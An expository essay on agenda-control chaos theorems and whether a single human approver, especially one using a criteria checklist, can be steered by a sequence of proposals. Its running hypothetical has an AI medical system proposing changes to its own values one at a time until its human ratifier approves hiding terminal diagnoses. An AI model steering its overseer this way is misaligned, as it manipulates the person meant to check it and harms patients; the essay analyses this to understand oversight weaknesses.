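# Whether agenda chaos applies to a single human ratifier or only to groups

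## How a series of majority votes can be steered almost anywhere

Agenda control is the power to choose which proposals come to a vote, and in what order. In the 1970s, political scientists proved several results, known as the chaos theorems, about how far this power extends under majority rule. Whoever orders the votes can often lead a group from almost any policy to almost any other, even though each vote is between two options and the majority gets the one it prefers. The theorems are about groups, and it is much less clear whether one person who approves changes one at a time can be led in the same way.

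Suppose an AI system that answers medical questions proposes changes to its own values, and a person has to approve each change before it takes effect. At present the system gives bad news plainly. It proposes to open with something gentler when the patient sounds frightened. The person compares the new version with the old one, prefers it and approves. Then the system proposes to leave out survival statistics unless the patient asks for them, and the person, who has met frightened patients, approves that too. Thirty approvals later, the system doesn't mention that an illness is terminal unless somebody asks in the right words. The person preferred each version to the one before it, but was never asked to compare the last version with the first and might not have preferred it.

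The *ratifier* is the person or body that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The *proposer* chooses which changes go to the ratifier and in what order. In the medical case the ratifier is one person and the proposer is the AI system; in a parliament the ratifier is the chamber and the proposer might be a committee chair. A *chain of approvals* is a series of changes, each of which the ratifier accepted over the version then in force. If the chain returns to its starting point, it is a *cycle*. If it ends at a version that the ratifier would not have accepted at the start in place of the starting point, it is *drift*. Drift does the harm, since a cycle leaves the ratifier with what they had. If the ratifier prefers the starting point to the end point of a drift, one more vote, with the starting point as the proposal, turns the drift into a cycle.

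Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the ratifier either prefers one or values both exactly equally. They are *transitive* if a ratifier who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when every member's preferences are complete and transitive.

### Three voters and four policies

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, use an example small enough to check by hand. Three voters choose among four policies, w, x, y and z. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks them z, w, x, y; voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w; and voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The policy in force is z. The proposer, who has no vote, likes w best, then x, then y, and likes z least. Three proposals do the job:

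| Proposal | Policy in force | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | z | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 |
| x | y | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 |
| w | x | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 |

Every proposal passes two to one, and the group ends at w, even though all three voters prefer z, the policy they started with. Voter 1 ranks z first and w second, voter 2 ranks z third and w last, and voter 3 ranks z second and w third. The proposer never holds a direct vote between w and z because w would lose three to zero.

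No voter makes a mistake in any single vote. Each time, two voters move up their own ranking by one place, and the third, a different person each time, falls from the top of theirs to the bottom. By the end each voter has gained one place twice and lost three places once, so everybody is one place down. Majority rule counts how many people gain but not how much the others lose, and a proposer who can choose the order of the votes can exploit this.

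The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this one in the eighteenth century. A *Condorcet winner*, named after him, is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. A chain of approvals stops once it reaches a Condorcet winner, but there is none among w, x, y and z.

### From a line to a plane

Three hand-picked rankings prove only that steering is possible. Political scientists study how often it is possible using a spatial model, in which each dimension is an issue, each policy is a point, and each voter has an *ideal point*, the position that voter likes best. In the simplest version, a voter always prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to their ideal point.

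Steering fails when policies lie on a line, as they do when the only issue is how much to spend. If three voters want 2, 5 and 9, a proposal beats the current policy exactly when it is nearer to 5, because the middle voter always has at least one of the others on their side. From a policy of 7 the proposer can get to 6 or 4 but not to 8, and every further vote brings the policy closer to 5. This is the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, states that with an odd number of voters, each preferring the nearer policy, the median voter can stand in for the whole electorate. The group's preferences are therefore transitive, because they match those of one person.

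This no longer holds when there is a second issue. Suppose voters A, B and C are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The policy in force is the middle of the triangle, about 0.58 from each voter, a compromise that would be hard to make fairer. The proposer then makes three proposals.

| Policy | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who approves the move |
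|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.289) | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.577 | starting point |
| (0.5, −0.28) | 0.573 | 0.573 | 1.146 | A and B |
| (1.487, 0.29) | 1.515 | 0.567 | 1.143 | B and C |
| (−0.4875, 1.43) | 1.511 | 2.063 | 1.137 | A and C |

The last policy is 2.6 times as far from A as the starting point was, 3.6 times as far from B and about twice as far from C. Three majority votes led to it, one step at a time, and everyone in those majorities voted honestly. The approving voters gained less than 0.01 in each vote, while the voter on the losing side lost 0.57 in the first, 0.94 in the second and 1.50 in the third.

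The proposer finds these points by reflecting the current policy in a line through two of the voters. A policy and its reflection in the line through A and B are equally far from A, and equally far from B. The reflection of (0.5, 0.289) is (0.5, −0.289), so a proposal that stops just short of it, at (0.5, −0.28), is slightly nearer to both voters than the current policy, and both approve it. The next proposal uses the line through B and C, and the one after that uses the line through A and C. The proposer can repeat this indefinitely.

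The proposer can also reach any other policy by first moving the group outward to one that is bad for everyone, then offering the policy they wanted. Suppose the proposer secretly sides with B and wants (1, 0), B's ideal point. Against the original compromise, (1, 0) loses two to one, because A and C would each go from about 0.58 away from their ideal points to 1 away. Against (−0.4875, 1.43), it wins unanimously, because A and C are by then so far from theirs that a distance of 1 is an improvement for both.

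### What the theorems require

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this works in general for voters who prefer the nearer policy. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption about distance and required only that each voter has a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any neighbourhood. For almost any two points, some chain of majority votes leads from the first to the second, even when every voter prefers the first.

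The theorem requires at least two dimensions, and majority rule or something structurally like it. Reading it as a recipe for agenda control requires further assumptions. Voters must vote sincerely, which in this literature means comparing the two policies in front of them and ignoring what might come up later. The proposer must know everybody's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, each as far from the last as it likes.

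There must also be no point that beats or ties all the others, a condition that is usually met because such points are rare. Charles Plott worked out in 1967 what it takes for one to exist. In Miller's version, for an odd number of voters with separate ideal points on a plane, one voter's ideal point must be the point itself, and the other voters must pair off so that the ideal points in each pair lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. With three voters, this means that all three ideal points lie on one line, and if one of them moves off it, no such point exists. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to electorates large enough to treat as a continuous distribution. There, the voters who want to move from the point in any given range of directions must exactly balance those who want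 to move the opposite way, which doesn't happen in real electorates.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem is usually cited alongside McKelvey's, and Miller complains that people often confuse the two. McKelvey's proposer has to jump from one policy to another, whereas Schofield's theorem is about continuous paths. In the triangle, every successful proposal jumps across the line between two voters. A policy that moved continuously would lose its majority on reaching that line, because from then on those two voters can't both gain. On a plane, continuous paths therefore stay roughly within the area that the ideal points enclose. Schofield's *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) later showed how instability grows with the number of issues. For an odd number of voters with smooth preferences, two dimensions are enough to eliminate an unbeaten point in almost all cases. In three dimensions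 the space splits into a finite number of regions, and a voting path connects any two points within the same region. In four or more dimensions, a voting path connects any two points in the whole space. For an even number of voters, each of these thresholds is one dimension higher.

This means that allowing only small changes does a lot to protect a group when there are two issues, but with four or more it may do very little except slow down the steering.

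### The pull towards the centre

The theorems show what is possible, but people long read them as showing what is likely. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) studied how hard the steering is and found that it depends on the size of a circle they call the yolk. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, meaning every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. All median lines pass through an unbeaten point if one exists; otherwise, they have no single point in common. The yolk's centre is a sort of generalised middle of the electorate, and its radius, r, measures how badly Plott's symmetry fails.

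From any policy, two votes are enough to reach any point nearer the centre of the yolk. Moving outward is slower, because a single vote can carry the policy at most twice the yolk's radius (2r) farther from the centre. In the triangle, the yolk is the inscribed circle, with a radius of about 0.289 and its centre at the original compromise, so no vote can add more than 0.577. The three proposals took the policy to distances of 0.569, 0.987 and 1.509 from the centre, staying within the limit each time but using most of it. Small groups also tend to resist outward movement better than the formula suggests. Feld and colleagues note that three voters in an equilateral triangle can force the proposer to use at least three votes to cover a distance that the general bound would allow in two.

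The proposer can move policy as far from the centre as it wants, but the number of votes needed grows with the distance, and the policy has to swing back and forth across the whole space on the way. Limiting the size of each change makes this much harder. In one of their calculations, r is 1 and no proposal may lie more than 6 from the policy in force. When the policy is 2 from the centre, the limit has no effect, and a vote can still increase that distance by the full 2 units. At a distance of 10, a vote can add at most 0.58, and at 30 it can add only 0.2.

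How reassuring this is depends on the size of the yolk. Miller reports simulations in which the yolk of several hundred randomly scattered voters has about a quarter of the radius typical of small groups, and majority rule then behaves almost as if an unbeaten point existed. Two polarised camps, however, can produce a much larger yolk that sits off to one side, up against the majority camp. Stricter voting rules also help. On a plane, any rule that requires more than two thirds of the votes leaves at least one point that no proposal can beat. Three voters deciding two to one don't meet that requirement, because their majority is exactly two thirds. In three dimensions, the rule must require more than three quarters.

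Laboratory committees mostly stay near the middle too. In *The uncovered set and its applications*, Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) summarise 103 sessions in which players earned more money the closer the final policy came to their assigned ideal points. In 101 of them, the group ended on a policy that no alternative would have improved for everybody at once. The researchers were testing a narrower prediction, that groups would end inside the *uncovered set*, which contains the policies that no other policy covers. One policy *covers* another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. With five players, 45 of 56 sessions ended inside the uncovered set. With 35 players, 20 of 47 did, or 29 counting near misses. Bianco and colleagues call this resounding support, which seems generous for the larger groups, though the outcomes clearly weren't scattered everywhere.

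However, these sessions don't refute McKelvey, because no one controlled the agenda. The computer or the experimenter picked at random who could make the next proposal, and the players voted on when to stop. A committee that doesn't drift far on its own might still be steered there by someone who knows which proposals to offer and in what order.

### Voters who look ahead

The voters in the four-policy example chose w over x without noticing where the series of votes was heading. A voter who had seen the agenda in advance might have acted differently. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, studied voters who are strategic throughout, and concluded that the way an institution builds its agenda limits the outcomes majorities can reach. In 1984 they made this limit exact, showing that if the proposer has to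 announce the whole agenda beforehand and the voters think ahead, the proposer can't reach any policy that the original policy covers.

In the example, the proposer announces y, then x, then w. When x comes up after y has passed, the voters know that w would beat x in the final vote, so they are really choosing between y and w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y, so x fails. Then w fails too, and the group stops at y. The proposer can do somewhat better by announcing x first and y second. Most voters prefer z to x, but they know that if they keep z, y will beat it in the next vote. They are therefore really choosing between x and y, and x wins. The proposer still cannot get the favourite, w, because z beats both w and x, the only policy that w beats. In the spatial model, the same reasoning limits the proposer to points at most 4r farther from the centre than the original policy, however long the agenda.

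A simpler and stronger rule is to bring the existing policy into the voting last, which Feld and colleagues point out is normal in Anglo-American parliamentary procedure. Whatever survives the amendments then has to beat the original head to head. This is a *start-to-end comparison*, a direct judgement of the latest version against the first, and it makes drift impossible in a single series of votes. In the example, w would have lost to the original three to nothing.

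Political scientists did not agree for long that voters' foresight limits the proposer's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article, argued that the earlier results covered only one type of agenda, and that Congress often uses other types. When all the types allowed by common parliamentary practice are considered, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

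Ali and colleagues give the more damaging reply. A proposer need not announce an agenda in advance, since a committee chair can see how one vote turns out before deciding what to bring up next. In their model, the proposer chooses each proposal on the spot, the number of rounds is known, and the voters foresee everything, yet the proposer gets w after all.

Working backwards shows why. In the last of three rounds, the proposer will offer the best option that can pass, so y will replace z, x will replace y, or w will replace x, depending on which is in force. With two rounds left, z leads to x, and y leads to w. In the first round, z is in force and y is proposed. Accepting y leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. The same two voters then approve x, and after that w, for the same reason.

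In the first round, voter 1 votes for y, their last choice, over z, their first, fully understanding the consequences. All three voters prefer z to w, but they end up at w because they could not have kept z. To keep it, they would have to reject y in the final round, and voters 2 and 3 would not do that. The voters have no way to bind themselves to reject y, and being more intelligent would not give them one.

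This depends on the choice problem being *manipulable*, which means that for every policy other than the proposer's favourite, there is another policy that both the proposer and a majority of the voters strictly prefer to it. In the example, y improves on z, x improves on y, and w improves on x, each time for the proposer and for a majority. Ali and colleagues prove that with a finite number of policies, no ties in anyone's ranking, and at least as many rounds as there are policies minus one, the proposer gets its favourite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. If it isn't, there are starting points from which the proposer can't get its favourite in any number of rounds.

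Manipulability is a different condition from McKelvey's, since it depends on what the proposer wants as well as on the voters. It also requires more dimensions. On a line it generally fails, because no change from a policy between the median voter's ideal point and the proposer's would benefit both the proposer and a majority. On a plane it fails whenever the proposer's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. So in the triangle, voters who looked ahead could stop some proposers with extreme aims, at least from some starting points. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work, states that, apart from exceptional arrangements of ideal points, the spatial problem is manipulable if and only if there are three or more dimensions.

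The reason is geometrical. In a three-dimensional policy space, imagine a flat sheet through any policy other than the proposer's ideal point, at right angles to the direction in which the proposer wants to move. A small move within the sheet barely changes the policy's distance from the proposer's ideal point. Provided no four of the ideal points lie in one plane, some majority will always want to move in some direction within the sheet. The proposer offers that majority a small move in that direction, tilted slightly towards its own ideal point. The tilt brings the policy closer to the proposer's ideal point by more than the sideways move takes it away, yet is slight enough that the majority still votes for the change. The proposer then repeats the process. If the dispute covers only two issues, the proposer can add a third, even one that everybody had considered settled in the proposer's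 favour.

Near-agreement among the voters does little to prevent this either. Ali and colleagues consider voters whose ideal points are close together and a proposer whose ideal point is far from all of them, and the proposer still ends up with their ideal policy. When the agenda is announced in advance, by contrast, the outcome stays closer to the starting policy the closer together the voters are.

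The proposer's power can depend on there being a final round. Suppose instead that talks continue until the proposer gives up or loses a vote. In the four-policy example, voters then know that if they accept x, the proposer will offer w next and a majority will accept it. Once y is in force, accepting x therefore means ending up with w. A majority prefers y to w, so it rejects x, and the proposer is stuck at y after one step. Since the same voters could not stop the proposer when there were three rounds, a proposer in this position has good reason to invent a deadline.

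If the policies include payments that can be shifted from one voter to another, the problem becomes manipulable however few issues it had before, and under simple majority rule the proposer needs at most three rounds. In each round the proposer can take money from someone and use part of it to buy the others' consent. Requiring near-unanimity only slows the proposer down. For example, 101 voters who require 100 votes in favour can hold out for at most 101 rounds. The guarantee fails only if a single voter has a veto.

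## One ratifier with a fixed ranking cannot be led in a circle

A lone ratifier can veto any change. A short proof shows that if they also rank the versions consistently, the steering that works on committees can't work on them.

Call the initial version v₀ and its successive replacements v₁, v₂ and so on, up to vₙ. The ratifier approves a change only if they strictly prefer the new version to the one in force, and their preferences are transitive. They preferred v₁ to v₀ and v₂ to v₁, so they prefer v₂ to v₀. Repeating this step along the chain shows that they prefer vₙ to v₀. They would have approved vₙ at the start if the proposer had offered it.

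A cycle is therefore impossible, because a chain that returned to v₀ would mean that the ratifier preferred v₀ to itself. Drift, which means ending at a version the ratifier would have refused at the start, is also impossible. The proposer gains nothing by splitting a large change into small ones, because the ratifier would approve in one step any version they would reach in thirty. If the number of versions is finite, the chain must also stop, because each approval moves the ratifier at least one place up their ranking. With 31 versions, there can be at most 30 approvals.

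In the four-policy example, the three voters as a group moved from z to y to x to w, even though all of them preferred z to w. If the proposer puts the same three proposals to just one of them, w never passes. Voter 1, who likes z best, rejects all three proposals. Voter 3 approves y, their favourite, and rejects the other two. Voter 2 approves y, then x, their favourite, and rejects w. Each voter ends up with a policy they like at least as much as z.

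The same goes for the person who approved thirty changes to the medical system. If that person had a fixed, transitive ranking, they would prefer the last version to the plain-spoken original. If they are appalled to see the two side by side, they can't have had such a ranking.

### Ties and gaps in the ranking

Preventing cycles requires a weaker condition than preventing drift. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, distinguish several conditions for orderly preferences. The weakest is acyclicity, which requires only that a chain of strict preferences never leads back to where it began. Suppose a ratifier prefers B to A and C to B, but has no preference between A and C. No proposer can lead this ratifier in a circle, because these preferences are acyclic. But a proposer can still get from A to C in two steps, although the ratifier would have rejected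 C as a direct replacement for A. Transitivity prevents this because it requires a ratifier who prefers B to A and C to B to also prefer C to A.

Completeness starts to matter when the ratifier approves ties. Suppose they approve any version that is at least as good as the one in force. If their preferences are complete and transitive, vₙ must be at least as good as v₀. The chain can return to its starting point only if every version along the way is equally good, because after a strict improvement the ratifier would have to approve something worse to get back to v₀. The proposer can therefore choose whichever of the equally good versions suits the proposer best, but can never lead the ratifier to a worse one. If the ranking is incomplete, a version can be "not worse" without being at least as good, and a ratifier who approves everything they can't call worse loses this guarantee.

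### Comparing the end with the start

Comparing the final option with the starting one can overturn a whole series of votes by a group, but it never overturns the approvals of a ratifier with a fixed ranking. It only requires one extra judgement from them, and their answer is the same before the first approval as after the last because their ranking doesn't change.

A ratifier who fails the test must have broken one of the premises. Passing doesn't prove that the premises held, because the final version can rank above the first but below one from the middle of the chain. A stricter test compares the latest version with every earlier one, since a ratifier who has a fixed ranking and approves only strict improvements must prefer it to all of them. After thirty approvals, this takes thirty comparisons, one of which the ratifier already made when approving the latest version.

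### What the proposer can still choose

The ratifier can be safe from drift and still get very little, because the proposer decides which improvements to offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this problem in local referendums on public spending. In its setter model, an agency (the setter) proposes a budget and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Nobody else can propose a budget, so the voters can't hold out for the one they would like best.

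A single ratifier now takes the voters' place. The ratifier's ideal point is 0 on a line, the version in force is at 10, and the proposer wants −15. The ratifier approves anything strictly between −10 and 10, so the proposer offers −9.9 and gets it. (If the ratifier approved ties, as Romer and Rosenthal assume their voters do, the proposer could get −10.) The ratifier gains 0.1, a hundredth of the 10 they would have gained from an offer of 0.

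Suppose the proposer had first won approval for 6. The ratifier would then approve only what lies between −6 and 6, so the proposer could get no further than about −5.9, 4 units short of what it could have reached without the intermediate step. Miller observes that if a voter with a single peak of preference on a line prefers y to x, every option they prefer to y is one they also prefer to x. This follows from transitivity alone, so it holds for any ratifier with a transitive ranking, on any number of issues. Each approval leaves the proposer with fewer options. In the triangle, by contrast, the proposer had power because moving the group outward made new proposals acceptable.

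A proposer who understands this ratifier therefore has no use for gradual change. The best strategy is one large offer that the ratifier only just prefers, and how much it brings depends on how bad the version in force is. With the same ratifier and the same proposer, and offers to one decimal place, the results are:

| Version in force | Proposer's best offer | Ratifier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
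| 6 | −5.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 | −15 | 5 |

If the fallback is 20, the proposer gets exactly what they want. Romer and Rosenthal's central argument is that the worse the fallback is, the more the proposer can extract. In one of their examples, a highway department offers to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one even though every one of them would prefer a smaller one.

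Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain sum each year without asking the voters. The sum depended on the district's finances in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. They predicted that, other things equal, districts with a small allowance would end up spending more, because their voters had to choose between the board's budget and hardly any schooling. For similar reasons, they doubted a plan in Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency whose programme nobody would let lapse could use the threat of a zero budget to get more.

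So the ratifier has to watch the version in force as well as the proposals. If the proposer can let that version deteriorate without anyone's approval, the ratifier may then approve changes they would have rejected earlier, because each change is still an improvement on the worsened version.

Romer and Rosenthal considered only a single vote. If the proposer knows the ratifier's ranking, extra rounds make no difference, even if the ratifier looks ahead. In the model of Ali and colleagues, the proposer reaches the final policy by repeatedly picking their own favourite among the options that would pass. Ali and colleagues assume several voters but note that their argument doesn't depend on majority rule. With one ratifier whose ranking is transitive, the process stops after one round. The proposer picks −9.9, and anything the ratifier would then accept in its place was also acceptable in the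 first round, when the proposer chose −9.9 over it.

Open-ended talks don't protect a lone ratifier, though they can weaken a proposer who faces a group. Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, trace the proposer's weakness to voters who protect one another's benefits to maintain their own bargaining position. A lone ratifier has no such allies, and when the status quo is 10, can only accept −9.9 or stay at 10.

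The proposer's knowledge does matter. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) analyses repeated offers to one veto player whose ideal point the proposer doesn't know. If both are patient, there can be an equilibrium in which the proposer loses most of their power, because the veto player can turn down a poor offer and expect a better one. Under some conditions, however, there is also an equilibrium in which the proposer does as well as if they could commit to all their offers in advance. The proposer does this by "leapfrogging", which means making an early offer that only a veto player with little to gain from change would accept. If it is rejected, the proposer can credibly demand more. Keeping their ideal point private may therefore help a ratifier, but it doesn't guarantee them a good offer.

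None of these proposers has the power that a committee chair has over a group when the problem is manipulable. With a lone ratifier, the problem isn't manipulable unless the proposer and the ratifier like the same version best, because nothing beats the ratifier's favourite. In the example, the proposer can't move a version at 0 or −3, because every change that brings it closer to −15 takes it farther from 0. Adding issues, which helps a proposer who faces a group, doesn't help here because the ratifier's ideal point remains unbeaten in any number of dimensions.

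### Groups that behave like one person

The ratifier in the proof doesn't have to be one person. If all the members of a committee have the same ranking, so does the committee. A committee whose members disagree can also behave like a single ratifier, as it does when policies lie on a line and the median voter represents the whole committee. Miller cites a 1972 theorem by Davis, DeGroot and Hinich that extends this result to a plane. If the ideal points have Plott's symmetry, the majority always prefers whichever policy is nearer to the central voter's ideal point, so its preferences are transitive, like that voter's.

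In most groups the disagreements don't balance so neatly, and then avoiding cycles depends on vetoes. Kenjiro Nakamura, a Japanese game theorist, worked out in the 1970s which voting rules are safe. A *winning coalition* is any set of people whose support is enough to pass a proposal. The *Nakamura number* of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Anyone who belongs to every winning coalition is a veto player, and the number then counts as infinite. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) restates the theorem that, for a finite set of options, every combination of acyclic preferences among the members leaves at least one option unbeaten if and only if the rule has a veto player or there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

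Three voters who decide by majority have three winning pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Any two of these pairs share a voter, but no voter is in all three, so the Nakamura number is 3. The rule can cycle with three options but not with two.

Kumabe and Mihara give a short proof that some option is unbeaten if everybody's preferences are acyclic and there are fewer options than the Nakamura number. The proof traces a group's cycle back to one person. Suppose that every option loses to some other option, and pick a winning coalition behind each defeat. Because there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, these coalitions must have a member in common, who prefers the winner in every defeat. The options are finite, so following the defeats from one option to the next eventually leads back to an earlier option. The common member's own preferences then contain this cycle, which contradicts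 the assumption that they are acyclic.

With enough options, the proposer can vary the majority so that nobody is always part of it, as in the four-policy example.

If a rule requires k votes out of n, and k is less than n but more than half of it, the Nakamura number is n/(n − k), rounded up. For a panel of nine:

| Votes required | Nakamura number | Options it can always handle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
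| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | infinite | any finite number |

Going from five votes to six achieves nothing by this measure. Even eight votes protect the panel only while there are at most eight options, and a proposer who can word a change in countless ways has far more than that. (The two-thirds threshold for policies on a plane is more lenient because voters who always prefer the nearer policy can't have every possible combination of rankings.)

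### Why a veto is weaker than unanimity

One member's veto is enough to stop cycles, but a series of approved changes can still leave the group with a version it would have rejected at the start. Suppose a panel has a chair and two other members, Ruth and Omar, and a change needs approval from the chair and at least one of the other two. From best to worst, the chair ranks the options C, B, A; Ruth ranks them B, A, C; and Omar ranks them A, C, B. The version in force is A. The proposer offers B, and the chair and Ruth approve. Then the proposer offers C, and the chair and Omar approve. If the proposer had offered C directly in place of A, Ruth and Omar would both have voted against it and it would have failed. The panel can't go back to A, because the chair would veto the change. The veto protects the chair, who gains from both changes, but Ruth and Omar are left with a version they both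 like less than the original.

This can't happen under unanimity, because every member approved every step. The proof for a single ratifier then applies to each member, so they all prefer the end to the start.

Vetoes are very hard to avoid in groups that may hold any combination of preferences. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied cycle-free rules that meet Kenneth Arrow's conditions. Such a rule must work for all combinations of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and judge any two options only by how people rank those two. If there are more options than people, somebody must be able to veto a minimum number of the pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairwise decisions that person can veto approaches 100%.

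Ruling out drift is harder still, because it requires the group's strict preferences to be transitive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, showed that the only rules left are what he calls liberum veto oligarchies, after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block legislation. Under these rules, a fixed set of people gets its way whenever it is unanimous, and the group treats the options as tied whenever the set is divided. The set can be the whole panel, which makes the rule unanimity, or just one member, which makes the panel effectively a single ratifier.

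The drawback of unanimity is that the panel may be unable to approve any change. In the earlier example, the ratifier is at 0, the version in force is at 10, and the proposer wants −15. A second ratifier with an ideal point of 4 would approve only versions between −2 and 10, so the proposer could get no further than −1.9, instead of −9.9, which is much better for the first ratifier. But if the version in force is 3, the first ratifier wants it lower, the second wants it higher, and nothing passes. No version from 0 to 4 can be replaced once it is in force.

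Miller notes that under unanimity an option is unbeaten if no change would help one voter without hurting another. With voters at 2, 5 and 9, majority rule leaves only 5 unbeaten, while unanimity leaves every point from 2 to 9 unbeaten. He warns that having so many unbeaten options can lead to gridlock, where the outcome stays the same even when voters change their minds. One person who insists that a change satisfy all of their own standards can get stuck in the same way.

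### What the proof takes for granted

Suppose the ratifier approves B over A on Monday and C over B on Thursday. Transitivity links these judgements only if both come from the same ranking. The protection of a single ratifier therefore rests on six premises:

1. The ratifier has one overall ranking, and does not switch between criteria from one comparison to the next.
2. The ranking is complete, unless the ratifier approves only what they strictly prefer.
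3. The ranking is transitive, and if the ratifier approves ties, this has to hold for ties as well.
4. The ratifier is steady, and gives the same answer whenever they face the same comparison.
5. Approving a change does not alter what the ratifier wants.
6. The same person makes every judgement, or else people who share the same ranking do.

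## One person who judges by several criteria

The proof that a single ratifier is immune to agenda chaos assumes that the ratifier has one overall ranking of the options. Many people who approve things for a living have a list of criteria instead. They compare two versions on each criterion and approve whichever does better on most of them. Even if they rank the versions consistently on every criterion, they can approve B over A, C over B, and then A over C, for the same reason that a committee can.

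The classic demonstration is May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, with no ties allowed.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

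Partner A beats partner B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. May thought these students had simply picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, points out that three choices without ties can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so students answering at random would have produced 15 or 16 circles, about eight in each direction. That is almost as many as May's 17, but all of May's ran in the same direction. If both directions had been equally likely, the odds against that would have been about 65,000 to one.

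The other 45 students ranked the three partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) report in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent. The rest either let another criterion override everything else or traded one criterion off against another. Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that May's students found majority rule "less than overwhelmingly appealing" as a way to choose a spouse.

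Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, was more sceptical still. He listed May's study among several that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who picks x over y and y over z more than half the time must pick x over z at least half the time. Seventeen people out of 62 can have the same circular preferences without the class as a whole violating this condition. Tversky attributed the earlier failures to find violations partly to weak statistical tests and partly to options that weren't designed to reveal circular preferences.

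Wang, He and He (2021) also found little support for May when they studied the same subject in *Transitive mate preferences*. When people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, their preferences rarely formed cycles, and transitive models fitted their choices better. May showed that some people probably count criteria, but his data can't support much more. However, the procedure a ratifier follows matters more here than the average student's habits, and a checklist can require anyone to count criteria.

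### Criteria in place of voters

Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny note in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that one can easily move from voting theory to decisions with several criteria by replacing "voter" with "criterion" and "candidate" with "action". They cite Arrow and Raynaud's *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986), which applied voting theory to industrial decisions and closely examined the defects of the majority method, which was then the favourite solution.

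Suppose the person who approves changes to the medical system scores each version from 1 to 4 for accuracy, kindness and clarity, and approves a new version if it scores higher than the current one on at least two of the three.

| Version | Accuracy | Kindness | Clarity | Beats the previous version on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | 2 | 4 | starting point |
| v₁ | 4 | 3 | 1 | accuracy and kindness |
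| v₂ | 1 | 4 | 2 | kindness and clarity |
| v₃ | 2 | 1 | 3 | accuracy and clarity |

After three approvals, the system is less accurate, less kind and less clear than it was at the start. The versions rank on the three criteria just as the policies ranked for the three voters in the four-policy example. The ratifier's rule, like majority rule, ignores the size of each loss.

One person can also be steered across a plane of options. Suppose versions differ in how bluntly the system speaks and how much detail it gives, and each criterion has its own ideal point, the mixture of bluntness and detail that serves it best. If these points form the equilateral triangle from earlier and two criteria out of three decide, the proposals that led the committee far outside the triangle lead this person there too, with the same distances at every step. McKelvey's theorem still holds because it depends only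 on the separate preferences and the rule for counting them, not on whether the preferences belong to three people or to one person's three criteria. As with the committee, if the three ideal points lie on one line, the middle criterion in effect decides alone, and the ratifier has a transitive ranking.

A single ratifier who uses a checklist may be easier to steer in practice than a committee. A committee chair has to find out what the members want, but a proposer can often read the checklist. Committee members can also vote against something they like to prevent something worse. A score for kindness doesn't depend on what the proposer plans to offer next, so as long as the ratifier follows the checklist, the sincere voting that McKelvey's proposer relies on is guaranteed.

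Demanding a more decisive win helps less than one would hope. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing options on twelve equally important criteria, who finds one option ahead on eleven of them. It seems obvious that this option is better. Yet the rule can produce a circle once there are twelve options. Let the first criterion rank them from 1 to 12. Let the second start at 2 and put 1 last, let the third start at 3 and put 1 and 2 last, and so on. Every option then beats the next one on eleven criteria, and option 12 beats option 1 on eleven as well. (The Nakamura number for 11 votes out of 12 is 12, so the rule is safe only with eleven options or fewer.)

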